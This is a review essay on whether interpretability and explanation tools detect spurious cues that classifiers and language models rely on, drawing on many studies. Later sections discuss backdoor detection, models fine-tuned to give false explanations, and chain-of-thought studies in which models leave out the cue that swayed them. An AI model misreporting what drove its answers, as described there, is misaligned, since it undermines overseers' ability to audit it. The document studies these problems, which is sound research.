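Artifacts can be hard to recover with an SAE because a cue does not always have its own feature, and a feature found in one SAE may be missing from another trained on the same model. Gadgil and colleagues looked for the single feature that best separated one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. Although sentiment is an obvious property of a review, that feature classified only 60 to 63% of new reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

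The features also change from one SAE to the next. Gadgil and colleagues repeatedly trained large SAEs on the same activations and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.20 and 0.37 for the three language models they studied (1 would mean identical features). Combining several smaller SAEs raised it to between 0.58 and 0.75. If one SAE has no feature for an artifact, another SAE for the same model may still have one, so a failed search in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the artifact.

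Even a feature that reappears reliably can be hard to interpret. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el" in Spanish. It might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or men, in which case the model is following Spanish grammar. No example in that dataset can distinguish the two interpretations, because the neuron would respond identically under both.

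The same ambiguity affects any search for an artifact that uses only the data containing it. In the biased biographies, a feature for women and a feature for nurses would be active on the same people. Marks and colleagues avoided this by interpreting their features on text from the Pile, a large and varied collection in which many women are not nurses. They didn't need labels for this text, but they did need text in which the artifact, gender, did not always coincide with the task label, profession.

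## Do the tools help people who do not know what to look for?

Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the problem before they judged any features. An engineer who must approve somebody else's classifier may have no idea what could be wrong with it. She has to notice something odd in an explanation, work out what it is and decide whether it matters. A tool can score well on a known artifact without helping her do any of this, so some researchers have tested people directly.

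### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran the best-known test in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on them. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

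"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

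Nobody had told the students about the snow, so this is evidence that explanations can reveal an unknown cue. But there was no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The classifier's two errors also strongly suggested that it relied on snow, and 12 students had already proposed this, among other patterns, from the predictions alone. Students' trust in the classifier is a poor measure of what they noticed. After the explanations, three students still trusted it but only two failed to mention the background, so at least one trusted it despite having noticed the cue.

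The same paper reports a less famous experiment with a natural artifact. In a collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, headers and authors' names help predict the topic. A classifier trained on these posts labelled 94.0% of test posts correctly but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations of its predictions to crowdworkers with no machine learning background and asked them which words to remove. The workers saw only this classifier and did not know the web pages existed, but retraining without the words they chose improved accuracy on those pages.

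This is arguably better evidence than the wolf experiment, because the workers improved the classifier without a warning, a second model or a revealing pair of errors. However, an author's name obviously has nothing to do with atheism. An artifact is much harder to recognise if it looks like a plausible reason for the prediction, or if the explanation can't display it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

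Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the most direct test of this problem. They used three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and identifying ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

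A "spurious score" measured how much each model relied on an artifact. It is the share of images that switch to the affected class when the artifact is added, among images that lack the artifact and that the model does not already assign to that class. If 180 of 200 such images switch, the score is 0.9. Reliant models had to score above 0.85 for one artifact, and control models had to score below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

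The researchers compared maps from four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They measured how alike two maps look with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used four comparisons:

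- Known signal: the reliant model's map of an image with the artifact, against an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: the two models' maps of an image without the artifact. A high value means that the reliant model's maps look normal.
- False alarm: the two models' maps of an image with the artifact. A high value is bad.
- False alarm against the ideal: the control model's map of an image with the artifact, against the ideal map. A high value is bad.

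These are the results for the tag and the blur, averaged over the three tasks:

| Artifact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
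| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible artifact, such as the tag, if the user already suspects it. They also conclude that the methods work poorly on the blur, raise false alarms and do not reveal an unknown artifact.

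Even the success with the tag is doubtful, because the control models' maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the reliant models' did. The difference in similarity was 0.04 for the gradient and 0.13 for guided backpropagation, which did best. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the control model (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). Clark, Oliveira and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks.

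The failure on blur is less certain than it appears from the table. An appendix reports similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the known-signal comparison on blurred hand X-rays, while the main results for that task are 0.13 to 0.21. The paper does not explain the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them as concepts, and raised few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the reliant and control models, so an engineer who did not think to test for tags would have seen nothing wrong.

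One possible remedy is to generate the list of concepts automatically. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions did better on the blur. For a test image with any of the three artifacts, more of the top-ranked training images had the same artifact if the model relied on it. But the user still has to choose a test image that contains the artifact and notice what the training images share. When the model relied on the artifact, more of the top-ranked images also came from the correct class, which could make that model look more trustworthy than a control.

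### What can a user with one model see?

The claim about unknown artifacts rests largely on the cause-for-concern measure. When this measure is high, even someone comparing both models' maps would see little difference, so a person with only the reliant model is unlikely to notice a problem. This is a sound argument against guided backpropagation, which scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on the tag.

The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. These methods produced different-looking maps for the two models, yet Adebayo and colleagues draw the same negative conclusion about them. The conclusion may be right, but these scores don't establish it, because two control models with different random starting weights might also produce maps that score this low. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have measured this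 baseline by comparing the control models with each other.

A low score wouldn't show that the method helps either, because the engineer has no control model to compare with hers. Her model's map of a hand could look very different from a control model's and still seem reasonable.

The measure also uses only images without the artifact. A model that relies on a tag may well use the bones instead when there is no tag, in which case an accurate map should highlight the bones. The score therefore partly reflects a poor choice of images rather than a fault in the tool.

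An engineer who doesn't know about an artifact may still have images that contain it. If a fifth of the available X-rays have a tag, the probability that ten random ones include at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 1% have a tag, it is about 10%. Other figures in the appendix suggest that the engineer would then see a difference between the maps. They appear to compare maps of hand X-rays with and without the tag for one model that relies on it, and give a similarity of 0.001 for the gradient and 0.37 for guided backpropagation. The engineer needs only one model to see this contrast, but still has to recognise what it means.

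### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a user study with the dog classifiers. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model, but only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with it. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, for comparison, only the model's predictions. One of the two groups received a warning about possible artifacts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend deploying the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

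The table shows the median ratings. An asterisk marks the conditions that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Control model, no warning | Control model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

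Without a warning, participants who saw only predictions, with no explanation, gave the reliant model a median rating of 4, while those who saw any of the three explanations gave it a median of 3. The explanations made people more cautious about a flawed model even though they did not know what to look for. But a 3 is only the middle of the scale, and according to the paper, no method led participants without a warning to "conclusively reject" the reliant model, and only TCAV did so with a warning.

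That doesn't mean they noticed the artifact, because influential images also lowered the median rating for the control model from 4 to 3 and may simply have made people doubt any model. SmoothGrad and TCAV left it at 4, which is more encouraging. Among people who had a warning, the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups both rated the reliant model one point below the control model, so the two tools did equally well by this comparison. Those who saw only predictions rated the reliant model one point above the control model.

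These medians are too coarse to support strong conclusions. People who got no warning gave the control model a median rating of 4 whether they saw SmoothGrad maps or only predictions, yet the paper marks the SmoothGrad rating as significant. A one-point difference in medians could also come from a large or small change in opinion. The study shows that explanations did not reliably make people reject a flawed model, but it does not show that explanations had no effect.

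A deployment rating also depends on both what someone noticed and how much they mind it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Adebayo and colleagues also asked participants for their reasons, and a count of how many mentioned the artifact would be a more direct measure of whether the tools helped people notice it.

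*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still used ratings, asking 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether maps from three models gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust in it. Neither rating tests whether someone can find an artifact, and a clear map that omitted an artifact might score well on both.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

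A person may miss an artifact because the explanation contains no trace of it or because the trace is hard to see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) try to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier, which predicts whether an explanation came from a model that relies on the artifact or from a control model.

For each planted artifact, the study trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 control models. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and was then tested on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50% is chance.

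The method has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if reliant and control models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

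The study used simple images of geometric shapes. The planted artifact was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise across the whole image. The last column of the table below covers the hardest images, which lack the artifact and come from classes that never had it in training.

| Dataset and artifact | Integrated gradients (%) | Influential examples (%) | Concepts (%) | Integrated gradients, hardest images (%) |
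|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 61.0 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 100 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 99.7 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |

All three kinds of explanation contained information about reliance on the artifact, sometimes even for images unrelated to it. The classifier sorted the 3dshapes maps almost perfectly, although people could see no obvious sign of reliance in them.

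The classifier learned from the labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which relied on the artifact it had to detect. The artifact was therefore hardly unknown to it, although the researchers present the result as evidence that explanations can help detect unknown artifacts. An engineer with one model has no such set of labelled examples. A test closer to the engineer's situation would train the classifier on squares and stripes and check whether it recognised models that rely on noise. The classifier could also be using other consistent differences between the two sets of models, including side effects of training on altered images.

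The work casts more doubt on the similarity measures. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heat maps, which highlighted the artifact, or the place where it would have been, exactly when they should, and other heat maps of pure noise. The classifier scored 82.3% with the ideal maps and 51.2%, no better than chance, with the noise. But the cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so a perfect method looked almost as uninformative as a random one. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images have a similarity below 0.001, so these scores evidently depend heavily on the images and how they are processed, and a rule of thumb for one set of maps may not work for another.

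### Normal variation between models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply the baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacks. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, and compared them with 24 anomalous ones. For each image, they computed

anomaly score = (average distance from the tested model's map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

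If these distances are 0.45 and 0.30, the score is 1.5. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary images and counted a model as detected if it scored higher than every normal network.

Four of the anomalous networks had been trained on images with the correct class number printed in the bottom right corner. The number appeared on 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the training images. Integrated gradients detected all four networks and guided backpropagation detected two, while Grad-CAM and two other methods detected one each. The ordinary images had no printed numbers, so an artifact can be detectable from maps of images that lack it. This weakens Adebayo and colleagues' general conclusion, at least for integrated gradients.

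Integrated gradients did much worse on other subtle problems. They detected only one of six networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. No method detected any of the three networks trained without examples of a particular class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the maps were most anomalous for the images that had a printed number. For integrated gradients, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.85 for the three networks that had trained on some images without numbers. For the network trained with numbers on every image, it was 0.42, which is within the range expected by chance. That network had never seen an image without a number, so its maps of such images may have been just as anomalous.

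The researchers designed these tests to be easy, and say that a failure is more informative than a pass. They acknowledge that users often have no normal models for comparison. Training 12 otherwise identical networks without the artifact would usually require knowing what the artifact was.

### Predicting what a biased model will do

People did considerably better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reused the wolf example and asked participants to predict a classifier's answers instead of rating it. In each of three sessions, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw an attribution map for each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of those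 who never saw maps.

The whole study had 1,150 participants, 242 of them on the husky and wolf task. The classifier in that task relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. People without maps correctly predicted 61.6% of its answers on average, and people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 82.5%, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion, which hides parts of the image in turn, scored 1.22, and SmoothGrad scored 1.20. The other three methods were not significantly better than no map. One group saw maps of visually striking regions, made without the classifier, and scored 0.95, so the benefit did not come simply from having something extra to look at.

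This study has the control group that the original wolf experiment lacked, and it measures understanding rather than trust. It doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' results, because the task was easier in several ways. Every photograph had a background, so participants could not miss the cue by looking at the wrong images, and the background was large and easy to name. The classifier was also wrong on half of the photographs, so that people could not succeed just by recognising the animals. These errors were a sign that the classifier was using something other than the animal, whereas an engineer checking an accurate model may see few errors or none.

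Attribution maps did not help people with a harder task, predicting when an ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what matters there. The highlighted regions of the two foxes look much alike, so knowing that the classifier uses the ears doesn't reveal which feature of the ears it uses. The same difficulty would arise with an artifact such as blur, which changes how a region looks rather than adding an object to it.

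A standard automatic test, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels, poorly predicted which methods helped people. If anything, methods that did better on the test were less useful.

*VisionLogic* (2025) reused this design to compare concept-based methods for explaining a classifier, again using huskies and wolves to test bias detection. Its own method had the highest utility of those compared, but in at least one of its three tasks it only approached the score of people given no explanation.

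### Cues that are right most of the time

The wolf classifier almost always followed the background, but many artifacts have a weaker effect. Sixt and colleagues studied these weaker cues with computer-generated animals made of blocks. The two species, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also correlated with species, but the background was not.

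The researchers verified which attributes the classifier relied on by changing one at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. Block shape and background reversed similar shares of predictions, but changing the shape moved the output in a fairly consistent direction, while the effect of changing the background was random.

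They then asked 240 people which of five attributes were relevant to the classifier. One group saw a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output. Another saw counterfactual edits, in which a network gradually altered an image to change the prediction, and a third saw automatically discovered concepts. After exclusions, the grid group answered 80.8% of the questions correctly, the counterfactual group 84.5%, and the concept group about 32%. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. The difference between the grid and the edits was not statistically significant.

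With the edits, 82.3% of participants recognised that colour mattered, compared with 59.2% using the grid. But 21% wrongly thought the background mattered, compared with about 4% using the grid. The averages obscure this trade-off. The edits had altered the background very slightly, and some people noticed. A counterfactual edit that changes an irrelevant feature can therefore lead people to think the feature matters, even if the classifier ignores the change.

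Participants' written answers suggest that many missed the colour because they expected a relevant attribute to distinguish the species every time, so they dismissed colour as soon as they saw blue animals of both species. People who thought in terms of probabilities did better. An engineer could easily make the same mistake with Waterbirds by seeing a few landbirds on water and concluding that the background doesn't matter.

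Even this test gave participants a list of five attributes to consider, and the students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study at least knew to look for words. People who use these tools in practice don't get such hints.

### When the map shows the problem

Recognising an artifact also requires relevant knowledge, so experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023 (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The 457 participants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, both with and without an AI model's help. Half of the participants saw an explanation with each of the model's decisions (OR Manager, *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias*, 2023).

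The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians became much less accurate when they used deliberately biased models. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians regain their accuracy.

Here the tool showed the cue to people who knew enough medicine to see that it was irrelevant, but their task was to diagnose a patient, not to audit a model. A clinician who sees one odd map may reasonably treat it as a quirk of that case. Someone who looked through fifty maps from the same model would be more likely to notice the pattern.

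## Does looking inside a model reveal more than testing its behaviour?

In several of these experiments, someone could have found the artifact without an interpretability tool. Twelve of the 27 students in the wolf experiment mentioned snow or the background before they saw any explanations. Swapping the actors' names exposed the shortcut in the GPT-2 classifiers, and UNMASK found that BERT relies on word overlap without having to examine the model's activations. So when a tool recovers an artifact, the model's inputs and outputs may already have been enough to reveal it. Ruling this out requires a behavioural baseline, in which the same investigator sees the same answers from the model but has no tool.

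Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder and put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the answers the investigator has seen, V any explanation the model has given, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The quantity I measures how much W reveals about Y when everything else is known. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, it can add nothing. This limit applies to an ideal investigator, but a real one may also benefit from a tool that only makes the evidence in D easier to notice.

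### Ten answers and a hidden rule

To measure what tools add in practice, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to follow hidden rules. Each input describes a case using ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples, so there is little doubt about what the models rely on. Unlike a dataset artifact, however, the rule is the whole task and does not compete with legitimate evidence.

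A third of the models learned to give only an answer. Another third learned to add a truthful reason, and the rest learned to add a false reason that cites fields the rule doesn't use. For example, a model that decides whether to violate a policy by checking the levels of oversight, logging and risk might cite the user's authorisation instead.

Two language models served as the investigator. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a model's answers to ten random inputs and had it propose a rule, which GPT-4.1 then used to predict the answers to 90 others. They repeated this procedure, each time adding one tool's output for the same ten inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) is a gradient-based attribution method. The logit lens translates each layer's activations into the words they make most likely, and circuit tracing maps how internal features combine to produce the output. To get a model's own explanation,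 the researchers started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, except in the last column, which shows how well the proposed rule identified the right fields for the models that had learned no explanation. That score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation | Fields named (no explanation) |
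|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Nothing (decision-tree program) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any tool.

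The last row shows the results of a program that replaces the language models. It finds decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a majority vote. Without looking inside the model, the program beat the language models that had no tool in all three groups, and it did as well as RelP on the models with false explanations. Some of RelP's benefit could therefore come from a better analysis of the same answers. However, the program relies on every rule being a decision tree, which an auditor usually wouldn't know. RelP was also clearly better at naming the right fields, which is stronger evidence that it reveals something the answers don't.

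Rules that use a single field are the closest match to a single strong artifact, and the tools added little for these rules. Among models without explanations, ten answers alone gave 94.4% accuracy, and RelP raised this to 96.6%. With two fields, RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, although the score for naming fields rose from 34.0 to 56.7. The investigator knew more about which fields mattered but still couldn't work out how the rule combined them.

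RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points when the investigator saw three answers instead of ten, so looking inside the model helped most when observations were scarce. Observations are often not scarce, though, and an engineer who can run a model can also choose its inputs. Changing one field at a time would often show directly which fields matter. The investigator in this study was given random inputs, and Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of inputs to future work.

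### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool's scores depend on. For 80 of the car models, they calculated importance scores for five fields that each take two values. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much additional variation depended on whether the model's rule used that field.

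For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation, and its role in the rule added only 2%. A field such as colour therefore tended to get a similar score whether or not the model used it. For RelP the figures were 3% and 56%, and for the plain gradient 5% and 19%. The logit lens fails here in much the same way as the attribution methods Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested on watermarks. The scores from those methods depended mainly on what was in the picture.

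The SAE result may be less general, because the researchers used ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2, which predate the hidden rules and may have no features for them. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better. The benchmark also suits attribution methods, because every cue is a labelled field in a known place. It includes no cues like word overlap, which has no particular location to highlight.

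More effort with the existing tools did not help much. Zhong and colleagues had an automated research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, including some that used SAE features and attention weights. The best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

The investigator in *Pando* could only interpret evidence that it was given. SAIA, the agent that Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, collects its own. It treats an image classifier as a function that turns pictures into scores, and never examines the activations. To investigate a bird detector, for example, it would:

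1. Look at the real images that score highest and propose cues, such as a beach.
2. Generate or edit pictures to test each proposal, and revise the list until it reaches a conclusion.
3. Generate ten pictures of birds that should score highly if the conclusion is right, and ten that should not.
4. Start again if the scores of the two sets are too similar.

Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

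Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 composite models, each combining an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For example, one composite returns the bird detector's full score if there is a bird and a beach, but a reduced score if there is a bird and no beach. The researchers built in the reliance on the attribute, so the ground truth is about as certain as it can be. But these models contain no learned artifact, so the benchmark can't show how well an agent handles the untidy cues that training produces. It is also of little use for testing a tool that looks for such cues in a network's activations.

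The closest baseline was an agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but without the final check. Another took the best of ten runs of that agent, and a third described the highest-scoring images without doing any experiments. SAIA's descriptions best predicted which new pictures would score highly, but that test favours SAIA because it closely resembles the check SAIA uses to revise its conclusions. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared pairs of descriptions with the truth. When reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's description to each baseline's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

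SAIA did worse on unusual cues, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's biases limit the cues it proposes. The image generator is biased too, and almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. An agent that accepts those pictures can't discover that a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, because it has no pictures of women in ties for comparison. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately made the generator favour men, and SAIA still found the reliance on men but needed more rounds.

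The agent also had help from its instructions, which listed kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographics and lighting, and gave the example of a surfboard detector that responds more strongly to beach scenes. Several of the benchmark's models rely on a beach setting.

Another ten models relied on two cues each. Five required both cues, for example a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both in four of these models. The other five gave a full score if either cue was present, and SAIA identified both in only one. The agent without the final check did not identify both cues in any of the ten.

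Either-or reliance is hard to detect by experiment because changing one cue has no effect while the other is present, as with redundant parts in *FunnyBirds*. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one cue, but that can't fully explain the result, because SAIA found neither cue in three of the five models. The result matters for natural artifacts that are similarly redundant, such as the traces of the hospital in the chest X-rays.

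SAIA also reported cues in ordinary trained models. It reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs selected to check this, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. SAIA also reported a cue for wine glasses in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but the scores on real photographs were 0.21 with the cue and 0.20 without it, so that finding hardly carried over from generated pictures.

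These runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 that is several generations old. SAIA's failures are therefore weak evidence about what an agent built on a current model would miss.

### A cue in the pictures or reliance in the model?

A newer automated method, by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, looks for unexpected associations in models such as CLIP when people use them to search a collection of images. One model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts words such as "smiling" from the captions. For each word, a program then calculates

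Δ = share of the top-ranked images with the word − share of all images with the word

A search for "good" among photographs of faces, for example, returned a disproportionate number of smiling ones.

Mistakes in the captions need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile for 80% of smiling faces and 10% of other faces. If the true share of smiling faces is 40% in the collection and 60% at the top of the ranking, the expected Δ is (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points, which is smaller than the true difference of 20 points but has the right sign. This assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in both sets of images, which may not hold if the top-ranked images are unusually clear.

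Parent and colleagues say that SPELUNKA recovers the background artifact in Waterbirds. Their evidence is that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" appear often in the captions of the test images. That shows only that the pictures contain water and trees. The same words would be frequent if the tested model ignored backgrounds, or if there were no model. The word frequencies also don't show a correlation between background and type of bird, and the test set was designed not to have one.

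A researcher could use the method to run a proper test on the same images by searching for "waterbird" and checking whether "ocean" is more common among the top results than in the whole set. Since each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, a large excess would suggest that the model's ranking depends on the scenery.

Another experiment in the paper does provide evidence about a model. Parent and colleagues converted a random half of a collection of television pictures to black and white, then used CLIP to search for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, which would have a probability of about one in a million if colour didn't affect the ranking. Because the researchers chose which pictures to convert at random, the difference can't come from the televisions. When they removed the direction for "black-and-white" from the representation of the query,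 both kinds of picture appeared about equally often.

### Asking the model what it used

Another behavioural test is to ask a language model to explain its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. If a researcher plants a cue in the prompt and verifies that it changes the answer, they can score the written reasoning like the output of any other tool.

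Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models multiple-choice example questions whose right answer was always the same letter. The letter is a planted artifact, since it predicts the answer in the examples but has nothing to do with the task. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models often chose the favoured letter for a new question, but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and argued in detail for whichever answer they chose. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

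Some models may favour one letter anyway. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which adapts the test to medical questions, therefore includes a control prompt whose examples keep their original answer positions. The paper counts how many predictions move towards the favoured letter.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a cue and kept only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer. A second language model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence; just repeating the cue did not count. With a cue stating that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

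Their closest equivalent to the repeated letter was a black square printed next to the right answer in every example, and next to a possibly wrong answer in the new question. The three reasoning models mentioned the square in 17%, 25% and 35% of cases, and the best non-reasoning model in 3%. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models mentioned it in close to 0% of cases. Reasoning models did better, but most still left out a pattern in the examples more often than they reported it.

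Checking for a switch is a good test of reliance because it applies to each question separately. However, the models changed their answers in about 1 to 5% of cases for unrelated reasons, while the cues typically made the reasoning models switch in 10 to 30%, so a few of the silent switches probably had nothing to do with the cue. Models could also score well by citing the cue even when it had no effect. When Chua and Evans used a score that also penalised these false alarms, the reasoning models kept their lead.

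Later studies found large differences between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depend partly on how the answers are marked, as three automatic classifiers produced rates up to 12.9 points apart for the same set of answers.

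Acknowledgement rates also depend on which text the auditor reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short final answer would leave out much of the reasoning anyway. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

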